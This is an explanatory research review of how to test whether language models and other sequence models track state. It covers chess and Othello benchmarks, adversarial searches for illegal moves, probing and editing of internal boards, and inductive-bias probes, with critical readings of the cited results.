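The main reason to do this is that some errors matter much more than others. A board that lacks only a king has 63 of its 64 squares right, or over 98%, but it is useless as a chess position. Similarly, a model that gets every square right but writes that it is Black's turn instead of White's is wrong by only one character, but the position it wrote has no legal moves in common with the true one.

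The continuation score can miss errors too. In the starting position, replacing the rook on a1 with a bishop changes none of the 20 legal first moves, because neither piece can move. Even the missing king may have little effect on the score. A chess program that rejects boards without a king would give a score of 0, but with a program that just lists no king moves, most sequences might still match.

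### GPT-4o on 10,000 games

The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 10,000 games from the chess site Lichess. They cut the games to five lengths between 5 and 50 moves, with 2,000 games at each length, and scored the model's boards at depth 4. Average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If p were constant, these scores would mean that about 88% and 35% of moves were legal at each step. Random boards after five moves scored about 0.0008, so GPT-4o was clearly following the shorter games to some extent.

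They also compared precision with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the written line into the correct one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across all the games, tau was 0.69, which means the scores agreed on about 85% of pairs if there are no ties. Among games of the same length, tau fell as that length increased, until the two scores were almost unrelated.

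Part of the overall agreement between the two scores is probably due to game length, since both get worse in longer games. The decline in agreement shows that the scores measure different things, but not that the continuation score is better. When nearly every board scores close to 0, the ranking among them may mean very little.

### Ten million games with the answers supplied

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) ask whether a network can learn to track a chess position if its training supplies the correct position after every move. This tests network designs more than language models, which have to learn from the moves alone. The training data comes from 10 million Lichess games. After each move, the network predicts 75 labels, one for each of the 64 squares and 11 for whose turn it is, castling rights, possible en passant captures and two move counters. A position counts as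 correct only if all 75 labels are right.

The experiment compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A transformer can look back at every earlier move, while a recurrent network updates a memory of fixed size as each move arrives. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer got 74.4% of positions right in new human games, and the recurrent networks got 96.6% to 99.1%. The table shows results for the largest networks, with 35 to 43 million parameters, on human games and on games of random legal moves. The random games average about 328 turns at full length, compared with 69 for the human games.

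| Network | Human games | Random games cut to human lengths | Full random games | Full random games, ignoring counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.10% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.64% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.01% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.43% |

Memorised games don't explain the transformer's near-perfect scores on human games. About 17% of the test histories also appear in training, but the transformer still scored 99.95% on the rest. Familiar patterns of human play do seem to help, since it got every position right in 99.6% of human games but in only 76.6% of random games of the same length. Still, it scored 97% on positions from random play, and a network that relied mainly on human habits should do far worse. The transformer has probably learned update rules that mostly carry over to strange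 positions.

The last column shows how much the ranking depends on what counts as the state. Gated DeltaNet has the worst strict score on full random games but the second best when the counters are excluded. One of those counters is the move number, which has no effect on what can happen next and so isn't part of the state in the sense used here. A score based on legal continuations wouldn't depend on it.

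Requiring every label to be right also hides how close a prediction is. Around turn 400 of the random games, the transformer got 96% of individual labels right, with about three wrong per position, but only 0.04% of its positions were completely correct.

### Four levels of difficulty

Some kinds of change are harder to track than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing variables in a computer program:

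- Fixed values (r-trivial): the program sets x to 4 and never changes it, so the model only has to find that line.
- Replaced values (aperiodic): the program sets x to 4 and later to 2, so only the latest value matters.
- Adjusted values (soluble): the program adds 5 to x, starting again from zero after some maximum, so every addition since the last replacement matters.
- Swapped values (general finite): x and y exchange values, so finding x may require following several other variables.

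The technical names come from algebra. "Aperiodic", for example, means that repeating any update u eventually stops making a difference, so uⁿ = uⁿ⁺¹ for some n. Setting x to 2 twice is the same as setting it once. Adding an hour on a clock face, however, always moves the hand, which returns to its starting point after 12 steps.

The accompanying benchmark, StateBench, has sequences of up to 64,000 updates to as many as 16 variables. The researchers generate a sequence with swaps and then derive the three easier versions from it. They keep the updates in the same places, so differences in length can't explain differences in scores.

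The first experiments trained networks with 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. Transformers learned to track fixed and replaced values at those lengths, but lost accuracy on longer sequences and never fully learned swaps. Gated DeltaNet handled the three easier levels perfectly even at 64,000 updates, and learned swaps at the training lengths. Theory predicts much of this, since a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't track swaps through sequences of every length.

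The next tests used models with ordinary language training. Two open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models chose the correct final state from five options about 90% of the time when values were replaced, but did no better than chance when they were swapped. Four commercial models from September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write out the final values instead of choosing from options. They did well on fixed and replaced values, but their accuracy on adjusted and swapped values fell to near zero as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

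That limits what these models can do, but it doesn't mean that they track nothing. As in the compression test, a single rare error can spoil a long sequence.

### What a written state can show

A correct board after a long game is strong evidence that the model worked out the state, because there are too many possible boards to guess the right one. However, it only shows that the model can do this when asked. When the same model predicts the next move, it may not work out the board, or may work it out and not use it.

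Showing a model the correct state may have only a limited effect. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested language models that issue commands, some of which the current state makes unsafe. Placing an accurate table of the state just before the command reduced violations from 49% to 32% of attempts for Qwen3-8B, and from 40% to 16% for Qwen3.5-9B. Both rates were still well above the models' rates when they used their own reasoning.

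Reasoning also complicates the test, because a model can write out the board after each move before it answers. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) gave models a starting position and up to 15 moves, counting each player's turn separately, and asked for the resulting position in FEN notation. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97% on the group of basic tasks that includes this one. Across the whole benchmark, reasoning raised its score from 44.0% to 79.3%. If the model replays the game in text, it is still tracking the state, but it relies partly on the text to do so, and a correct answer doesn't show that its activations ever held the whole board at once.

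A long written derivation does not prove that a model tracked the state. *PetriBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, collapsed on questions about changing systems when the researchers disabled its internal reasoning. The model still wrote visible derivations, some as long as before, but it often stated intermediate results without working them out.

Wrong answers can be misleading as well. In FEN, "4P3" means four empty squares, a white pawn and three empty squares. If a model writes "3P4", it may have lost track of the pawn, or it may have miscounted the empty squares. The wording of the task can also affect accuracy. In StateBench, small pretrained models were nearly perfect on fixed values when the task involved "magic numbers" hidden in a passage of text, but close to chance when the same sequences described spreadsheet cells.

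One good control is to ask for the state before anything has changed. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells and a list of events, such as moving objects or reflecting a region, and asked for the final grid. With no events, all six copied the grid almost perfectly, so the output format was not the main obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol got 95% of grids exactly right after one event and 13% after 64.

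Xu and colleagues also count wrong cells, but only in answers that form a valid grid, which separates bad tracking from unreadable output. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar exact scores, but on the 84 grids that both got wrong, the median number of wrong cells was 14 for Kimi and 67 for MiniMax.

A useful extension would be to give a model the same history in two separate runs, asking for the board in one and the next move in the other. If the model writes a knight on the wrong square and, in the other run, tries to move it from that square, both answers probably depend on the same mistaken record. If its moves are legal on the real board but not on the one it wrote, the written board is poor evidence of how it predicts moves.

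## Searching for legal histories that make a model break the rules

Tests that draw histories at random, or take them from real games, can miss situations that a model rarely encounters. Balogh and Jelasity search for these situations deliberately. They have a language model play Black in chess against an opponent that makes only legal moves, chosen to provoke an illegal reply.

### What soundness requires

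W(s) is the set of legal next moves after a history s, and m(s) is the model's reply, which in the main experiments is its top prediction. The model is sound if m(s) is in W(s) for every legal history s that leaves at least one legal move, so a single illegal reply to such a history disproves soundness.

Soundness is at least possible to learn from examples, unlike full recovery of the rules. Testing it also requires no cut-off for which moves a model "allows", because only the chosen move counts. A model that never plays legal but bad moves can still be sound.

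The drawback is that a model can be sound without tracking the state, like the program that names opposite moves for the lift. Chess has no obvious trick of this kind, because the opponent can capture or pin whichever piece the trick relies on. Soundness in chess would therefore be good evidence of state tracking.

### The opponents and the models

Balogh and Jelasity compare five ways of choosing White's moves:

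- Look-ahead: for each legal move, the opponent finds the illegal reply to which the model would give the highest probability, and plays the move for which this probability is greatest.
- Probe error: the opponent plays the move after which a probe reads the board from the model's activations least accurately.
- Detours: the opponent plays the legal move that the model considers least likely, as in the harsher detour test on taxi routes.
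- Random: the opponent plays any legal move.
- Model's favourite: the opponent plays the legal move that the model considers most likely.

Suppose the model's most likely illegal reply has a probability of 5% after one White move and 30% after another. The look-ahead opponent plays the second move. The model may still reply legally if some legal move has a probability of 40%, in which case the game continues and the opponent tries again.

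The researchers trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game is longer than 150 turns, counting each player's move as one turn.

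One objective is ordinary next-token prediction. Another trains the model to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every square the chosen piece can reach. This addresses the complaint that next-token training doesn't separate illegal moves from bad ones. The other two add a board probe to each of these objectives and train it with the network, so training also rewards the network for representing the board in a form the probe can read.

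Each model played every opponent from 1,000 ten-turn openings taken from its own training games. The table shows the failure rates of two of the models, both trained with ordinary next-token prediction. The last three columns are for the Lichess model after random openings it had not seen.

| Opponent | 10 million random games | Lichess, familiar openings | Lichess, 20 random turns | 40 random turns | 60 random turns |
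|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | 97.2% | about 38.5% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Probe error | 54.1% | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Detours | 51.6% | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Model's favourite | 17.2% | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

None of the 24 models is sound, although on ordinary games the models trained on the largest dataset of each kind (random, Stockfish and Lichess) made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The look-ahead opponent is by far the strongest, while detours do no better than random moves against either model in the table from familiar openings. The results are similar for 24 more models with a newer design, LLaMA. The look-ahead opponent beat the LLaMA versions of the two models in the table in 97.9% and 65.9% of games from familiar openings.

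### What counts as a failure

These figures include both illegal moves and false predictions that the game was over. Of the 10-million-game model's games against the look-ahead opponent, 44.5% ended with an illegal move and 50.2% with a false prediction. Such a prediction is an error, since every random game in the training data ends according to the rules, but it may not mean that the model has lost track of the pieces. To recognise checkmate, a model must work out that every escape fails, and this model correctly predicted the end of only 68% of games that finished in checkmate or stalemate.

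False endings are harder to count against the Lichess model, because 70% of its training games ended when a player resigned, the players agreed to a draw or someone ran out of time. A good predictor of human games should therefore sometimes predict a resignation. When the opponent played the moves the model gave the highest probability, false endings accounted for 21.2 percentage points of the 28.7% failure rate, and illegal moves for only 3.0.

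Many models also collapse once a game passes 150 turns, especially those trained to spread their probability over all legal moves. The Lichess model trained this way failed in 91.4% of games against the random opponent, but illegal moves and false endings account for only 16.7 percentage points of that. Its games lasted 132 turns on average after the opening, compared with 50 for the ordinary Lichess model. Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models have no abstract representation of the board that works for games of any length. A simpler explanation is that these networks, which follow the GPT-2 design, learn a separate vector for each position in a text, and training never reached the later positions. Even a model that represented the board perfectly could fail there. The LLaMA models, which encode text position differently, can sometimes keep making legal moves past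 150 turns.

Moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece are the only kinds of illegal move that clearly suggest the model is tracking the board incorrectly. The most common kinds include moving a piece that is blocked or must stay put because of a check, and moving a king next to the enemy king. A model could make these mistakes because it has the wrong board or because it applies the rules badly to the right one. Testing the model on the same position reached through a different order of moves would help distinguish these causes. If it makes the same illegal move after both histories, the problem probably lies in how it handles that position. If it makes the mistake after only one, that suggests it lost track of the history.

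### Unfamiliar openings

When games start from familiar openings, the Lichess model seems much closer to sound than the model trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was staying close to games like those in its training data, since it gives most of its probability to a few good moves. They tested this by starting games with sequences of random legal moves that appear nowhere in the training data. After 60 such turns, the look-ahead opponent beat the model in 86.4% of games. The random opponent's success rate rose from 10.7% to 49.5%, which is even more telling because that opponent doesn't search for errors.

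Random openings may also change how the model plays. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that chess models trained on Lichess games estimate the players' skill. A probe for skill classified 99.4% of games with random openings as played by weak players. After 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate against a weak version of Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and strengthening the signal for high skill raised it to 43.2%. So a model may play worse after a random opening because it predicts weak play, even if it tracks the pieces correctly. Illegal moves still count as errors, since weak players on Lichess also have to move legally. But weaker play may prolong a game and spread probability over more moves, which gives the model more chances to make an error.

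Models can also make illegal moves in unfamiliar positions when there is no history to track. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer that receives the position itself and predicts Stockfish's best move. It made legal moves on all of the ordinary test boards, 97.2% of boards with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, 96.5% of shuffled starting positions, and 90.2% of artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. With an error rate of 3% per move, more than half of games with 25 replies would contain an illegal move (1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.53). Some of the Lichess model's failures may therefore come from applying the rules badly in strange positions rather than from losing track of the board.

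### Whether the models use the board that the probe reads

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board state their probes decode has little to do with the moves the models choose. The probes are linear and read the network's last layer after each completed move. They classify each of the 64 squares as empty or as one of six types of piece in either colour, which makes 13 classes.

The opponent that maximises the probe's errors makes the probe much less accurate, but it is often worse at getting the model to play illegal moves than an opponent that plays at random. Training the probe with the network also does little to make the model's moves legal. In the ordinary Lichess model, the probe identified 91.8% of pieces correctly, and joint training raised this to 99.99%. Yet the look-ahead opponent's success rate from familiar openings fell only from about 38.5% to 35%, and the rate of legal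 moves in ordinary games hardly changed.

The most direct comparison uses gradients. The gradient of the probe's error with respect to the last-layer vector gives the direction in which a small change to that vector would increase the error fastest. The gradient of the next-token prediction error does the same for that error. If the probe and the prediction depended on the same features, one might expect the two directions to overlap. Averaged over 10,000 games, the cosine distance between them (one minus the cosine of the angle) ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 across the 24 models, where 1 means perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the vector.

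They also examined the illegal moves that the probe-error opponent provoked. If the model chose its moves from the probe's board, many of these moves should be legal on that board. For models trained on the largest dataset of each kind, only 2% to 19% were, compared with 26% to 58% for models trained on 500,000 games. (These figures follow the table's caption. The paper's main text describes the ratio the other way round, which doesn't fit the jointly trained probes, whose boards are almost perfect.) So for the models trained on the largest datasets, the probe usually had enough of the board right to rule out the move that the model made.

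This is good evidence that an accurate board in the last layer doesn't guarantee legal moves, but much weaker evidence that the models don't use a board. These vectors have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so one would expect nearly perpendicular gradients by default. The gradients also depend on the current errors. When a jointly trained probe makes almost no errors, its gradient reflects tiny remaining uncertainties, which may have nothing to do with the next move.

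Suppose a simple network for the lift stores the floor in a middle layer, and a later layer uses it to compute a score for "up". The last layer then contains only that score and a leftover copy of the floor. A probe reads the copy, while the prediction depends only on the score, so their gradients are exactly perpendicular. Changing the copy in the last layer would not affect the prediction, even though changing the floor in the middle layer would.

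Real networks can behave like this. Karvonen removed a piece from the internal board of an eight-layer chess model and counted how many of its moves were legal on the edited board. Editing only the fifth layer raised the share of legal moves from 41.0% to 85.5%, while editing only the last layer raised it to 42.5%. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar pattern in a vision transformer that counts objects. In the final layers, they could read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the corresponding activations, but replacing them did change the answer.

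The angle between a probe and the direction that a model uses can also be misleading. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a direction in Llama-2-7B that, when edited, changes the model's prediction of a person's birth year. An ordinary linear probe for birth year pointed 84.7° away from this direction, while a probe with a penalty on large weights came within 26.3°. Their theory covers probes that predict numbers, not ones that classify pieces, but it shows that a probe can be nearly perpendicular to a direction that the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that the geometry of a probe's weights doesn't identify which features drive a model's behaviour.

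The closest comparison is a 12-layer GPT-2 model trained on 94 million Lichess games, with almost the same tokens as Balogh and Jelasity's models. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) used probes to remove the piece this model was about to move from its internal representation of the board. The probability the model gave to tokens that fit a legal move on the edited board rose from 41.0% to 88.8%. Random edits of the same size left its top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. Like the successful edits of Othello boards, this is direct evidence that predictions depend on an internal board.

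One result in the table of unfamiliar openings also suggests that the board matters. After 60 random turns, joint training with a probe reduced the Lichess model's failure rate from 49.5% to 34.3% against the random opponent and from 86.4% to 79.7% against the look-ahead opponent. With only one model of each kind, this could be luck in training, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that joint training has a negligible effect. Balogh and Jelasity have released their models in *chess-models*, so other researchers could train probes on the middle layers and edit the board there.

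### What one counterexample proves

One illegal reply proves that a model is not sound, however many legal moves it has made. The model may still depend on an internal board, because that board could be occasionally wrong, or the model could fail to account for a check even when the board is correct.

Very rare errors can also produce a high failure rate under search. The model trained on 10 million random games makes an illegal move about once in 700 moves on ordinary games. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so the look-ahead opponent can inspect about 30 possible positions per turn. If errors were scattered at random, it would find one on about 4% of its turns (1 − 0.9986³⁰). After a 10-turn opening, the opponent, playing White, has 70 turns before the 150-turn limit, which is enough to find an error in about 95% of games. The observed failure rate of 97.2% is close to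 this estimate.

This estimate is rough because false endings caused half of the failures and errors probably cluster in certain kinds of position. It also doesn't work for every model. The Lichess model has almost the same ordinary error rate but failed in only about 38.5% of games from familiar openings. The search is useful because it can distinguish models with similar ordinary accuracy.

How much rare errors matter depends on who chooses the inputs. An error rate of one in 700 may offer little protection if an attacker can choose them, but the ordinary error rate is a better guide when the inputs resemble the training data. A search that finds no errors doesn't prove that the model always follows the rules, because a stronger opponent or a more unusual opening might still find one.

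## Testing what a model infers from a few new examples

A model may do well on its training task without learning anything that helps with other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore test models on new tasks. They fine-tune a model (continue its training) on a small new dataset, then look at the answers it gives for cases outside that dataset. If a model organises Othello games by position, whatever it learns about one game should carry over to any other game that reaches the same position.

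The idea comes from the history of astronomy. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws give the same orbits, but Newton's laws also cover pendulums and cannonballs. In a thread on the paper, Vafa (2025) writes that predictions apply to one task, while world models generalise to many. The compression and distinction tests, which some of the same researchers devised, examine only a model's outputs on the task it already performs.

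### How the inductive bias probe works

A few examples always fit more than one rule. The sequence 2, 4 could continue with 6 or 8, so any learner must favour some rules over others. These preferences are its inductive bias. The test is called the inductive bias probe, but it is unrelated to the probes that read a state from activations.

For a world with a finite number of states, the procedure is:

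1. Give every state a label, 0 or 1, by flipping a coin.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 histories, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Record the label that this copy predicts for other histories.
4. Repeat with new coin flips, 100 times in all, and compare the predictions for pairs of histories.

Write φ(x) for the state after history x, and m_D(x) for the label that the model predicts after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores measure the bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and towards distinguishing state (D-IB):

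- R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))
- D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of histories. Neither score measures whether a prediction is correct, because a dataset may contain no information about some states, and any label for those states would be acceptable.

In the four-floor lift, the histories "up" and "up, up, down" lead to floor 1, while "up, up" and "up, up, up, down" lead to floor 2. The table shows the labels that three imaginary models predict for each history in four fine-tuning runs. An entry of 0011 means the model predicts 0 in the first two runs and 1 in the last two.

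| The model groups histories by | up | up, up, down | up, up | up, up, up, down | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0011 | 0011 | 0101 | 0101 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Last move | 0011 | 0101 | 0011 | 0101 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Legal next moves | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 1 | 0 |

A model that tracks the floor gets a D-IB of only 1/2, because coin flips give two floors the same label half the time. The last model can't tell the floors apart, because the lift can go up or down from either. Its perfect R-IB means little without D-IB, as does compression without distinction. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores in their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

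### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The best-known experiment uses a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence lists the coordinates of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. The model predicts orbits accurately. One step ahead, its mean squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. At 100 steps ahead, its error is still about 1,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

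The state here consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues replace the coin flips with labels that are linear functions of the state. They then compare the model with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. If the oracle makes similar predictions for two histories, the model should too. But the model often made different predictions for orbits in similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

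The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on planets in our own solar system, using the true forces for 1% of the observations. Many of the predicted forces pointed the wrong way. Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but one of the formulas they got was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

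The five samples are random draws of 1,000 predictions from a single fine-tuned model, so the changing formulas show only that no short formula fits the model's predictions well. Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

A smaller experiment tested three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the forces at the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models knew Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. All three models are now well out of date.

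### Lattice and Othello

The lattice is a version of the lift with an extra move for staying put. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of positions from two to five and trained five kinds of network, four of them recurrent, on random walks. For Othello, they trained on 20 million games. Every trained network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

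In Othello, two random games rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by checking whether two histories contain the same moves. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that are all reorderings of the same moves, along with the shorter histories they contain. This control is sensible, but it limits the scores to a tiny part of the game.

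In each cell of the table, the score on the left is for a network that began fine-tuning with random parameters, and the score on the right is for one that had first learned to predict moves. The last column comes from a separate task, in which the networks learned to determine whether Black or White has more discs on the board.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB | Accuracy on disc majority |
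|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

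The lattice scores are for five positions. The networks did well with two or three positions, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. The transformer's R-IB of 0.48 is poor, since 100 labelled histories provide about 20 examples of each position.

The Othello scores are harder to interpret. Training the transformer to predict moves did not improve its R-IB and made its D-IB worse, yet the same training raised its accuracy on disc majority from 75.4% to 95.6%. The transformer had clearly learned something about the board that helped with a new task that depends on the board, but the probe did not detect it.

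Vafa and colleagues report the opposite, that networks with better scores transfer better to new functions of the board. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give its correlations with accuracy on three such tasks, without signs, as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations are almost exactly the same size but all negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. The untrained RNN strongly influences this result because its D-IB of 0.99 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5. The correlations are still negative among the five trained networks, at about −0.6 to −0.7, although five is too few to prove much.

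R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8. The problem seems to be D-IB, which a network can raise by making haphazard predictions.

### Two boards with the same legal moves

If these networks don't group histories by state, they may group them by something else. Vafa and colleagues suggest the set of legal next moves, which is all a network needs to choose a legal move.

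Suppose Black opens with E3 in one game and F4 in another. Either move turns the white disc on E4 black and leaves White with only the disc on D5. Black then has discs on D4, E4 and E5, plus E3 in the first game or F4 in the second. On both boards, White's only legal moves are D3 (trapping D4), F3 (trapping E4) and F5 (trapping E5).

The difference affects which moves are legal one move later. If White plays F3, Black can reply with G3 in the first game, which traps F3 between G3 and E3. In the second game E3 is empty, so G3 is illegal. A model that groups boards by their legal next moves would still give the two openings the same label in every fine-tuning run, even if the correct label depended on whether E3 was occupied.

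The researchers tested for this by splitting D-IB in two. One part uses only pairs of different states with the same legal next moves, and the other uses pairs whose legal next moves differ. A model that grouped states only by their legal next moves would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second.

| Network | Lattice, same moves | Lattice, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
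|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network is more likely to merge two states when the same moves are legal in both, and the paper reports that all of these differences are statistically significant. But in Othello, the networks still separate many boards with the same legal moves and merge many boards with different legal moves.

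It also explains very little of the low overall score in Othello, because almost all of the merging that lowers D-IB happens between boards with different legal moves. The transformer's D-IB is 0.624 over all pairs of different boards and 0.625 over pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must be too rare to matter much. For the other networks, the two figures differ by at most 0.001.

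Some of the gap may also arise because states with the same legal moves are more alike in other ways. On the five-position lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 steps for pairs with different legal moves. A network that confused nearby positions, whatever their legal moves, would produce a gap in the same direction. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common too. Comparing only pairs that differ by the same number of steps or squares would help separate the two explanations.

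The paper's other evidence comes from fine-tuning a model to write out the Othello board. When the model got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often still matched the real board's. Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that the model recovers "enough of" the board to work out the next move. That may be right, but many errors don't change the legal moves, like the misplaced rook in the starting position in chess. To judge their interpretation, one would need to know how often the legal moves stay the same when someone changes the same number of squares at random.

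### Why next-token training might merge states

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives the idea some theoretical support. It analyses a simplified model in which training can set the final vector for each context freely. As regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) shrinks towards zero, the vectors for contexts with the same set of possible next tokens converge on the same direction. The model can still give those tokens different probabilities in each context, because smaller components of the vectors keep that information.

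This applies to the vectors from which a network computes its next prediction, but earlier layers can keep more information. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested a transformer on a process that repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third bit that says whether they differ. Different beliefs about the hidden state of this process can lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The transformer still represented such beliefs differently, though not in its final layer. A linear function of activations from several layers recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), while next-bit predictions accounted for only 0.31.

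A transformer can drop them there because it can look back at the whole history when it predicts the following token. A recurrent network has to keep them in memory to avoid losing track of the state on the next move. This might be why the recurrent networks beat the transformer on the lattice. Teoh and colleagues' extra training objective, in which a transformer predicts its own next internal vector, similarly encourages it to keep such information. They prove that, in the ideal case, predicting one step ahead is enough to make each vector a full summary of the history.

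New tasks may then be difficult because fine-tuning starts from a final layer that has lost some distinctions that earlier layers still have. In that case, the fine-tuned model's failure to distinguish some states would be weak evidence about whether the original model tracked the state.

### What fine-tuning can reveal

Fine-tuning changes the network, so the scores may partly reflect the fine-tuning procedure. For the Othello transformer, fine-tuning for more than 50 steps makes little difference, but increasing the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500 lowers R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raises D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. With ten examples, a network probably gives almost every history the same prediction, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB. The transformer has the highest R-IB of the five networks with 10 examples but the third highest with 500.

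It isn't clear how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes many effects of fine-tuning as poorly understood, but cites work from 2023 arguing that it adds only a thin wrapper around what a model can already do.

Vafa and colleagues would reply that fine-tuning is part of what they are testing, since they define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns predictions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that they are not asking whether models are capable of forming world models, only "have they done it so far?" Their test measures the right thing for someone who wants to adapt a model to a new scientific problem with little data. But a low score shows only that a model doesn't use the state by default when it learns a new task. The model may still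 represent the state and use it to predict moves, as the successful edits to Othello-GPT's internal board suggest.

The paper argues against relying on ordinary probes because they may read several different descriptions of the state from the same activations without showing which one the model uses. This criticism is fair, but information that a probe can read does seem to matter for later learning. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes and then improved them with reinforcement learning. With a fixed amount of fine-tuning, how accurately a probe could read the cube's state strongly predicted how much a model improved.

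Because the labels are coin flips, D-IB also penalises a model for expecting similar boards to have similar labels. A good learner should expect this, since it holds in most real tasks. For example, moving one disc rarely changes who is ahead. The general version of the probe can restrict the labels to functions that vary smoothly with the state, but the Othello version allows any function.

### Is force the right thing to look for?

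A model can predict orbits without computing forces, by working out the ellipse from earlier positions and continuing along it. For a given star, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the direction of travel determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. A model that stored all three would therefore have the whole state in different coordinates.

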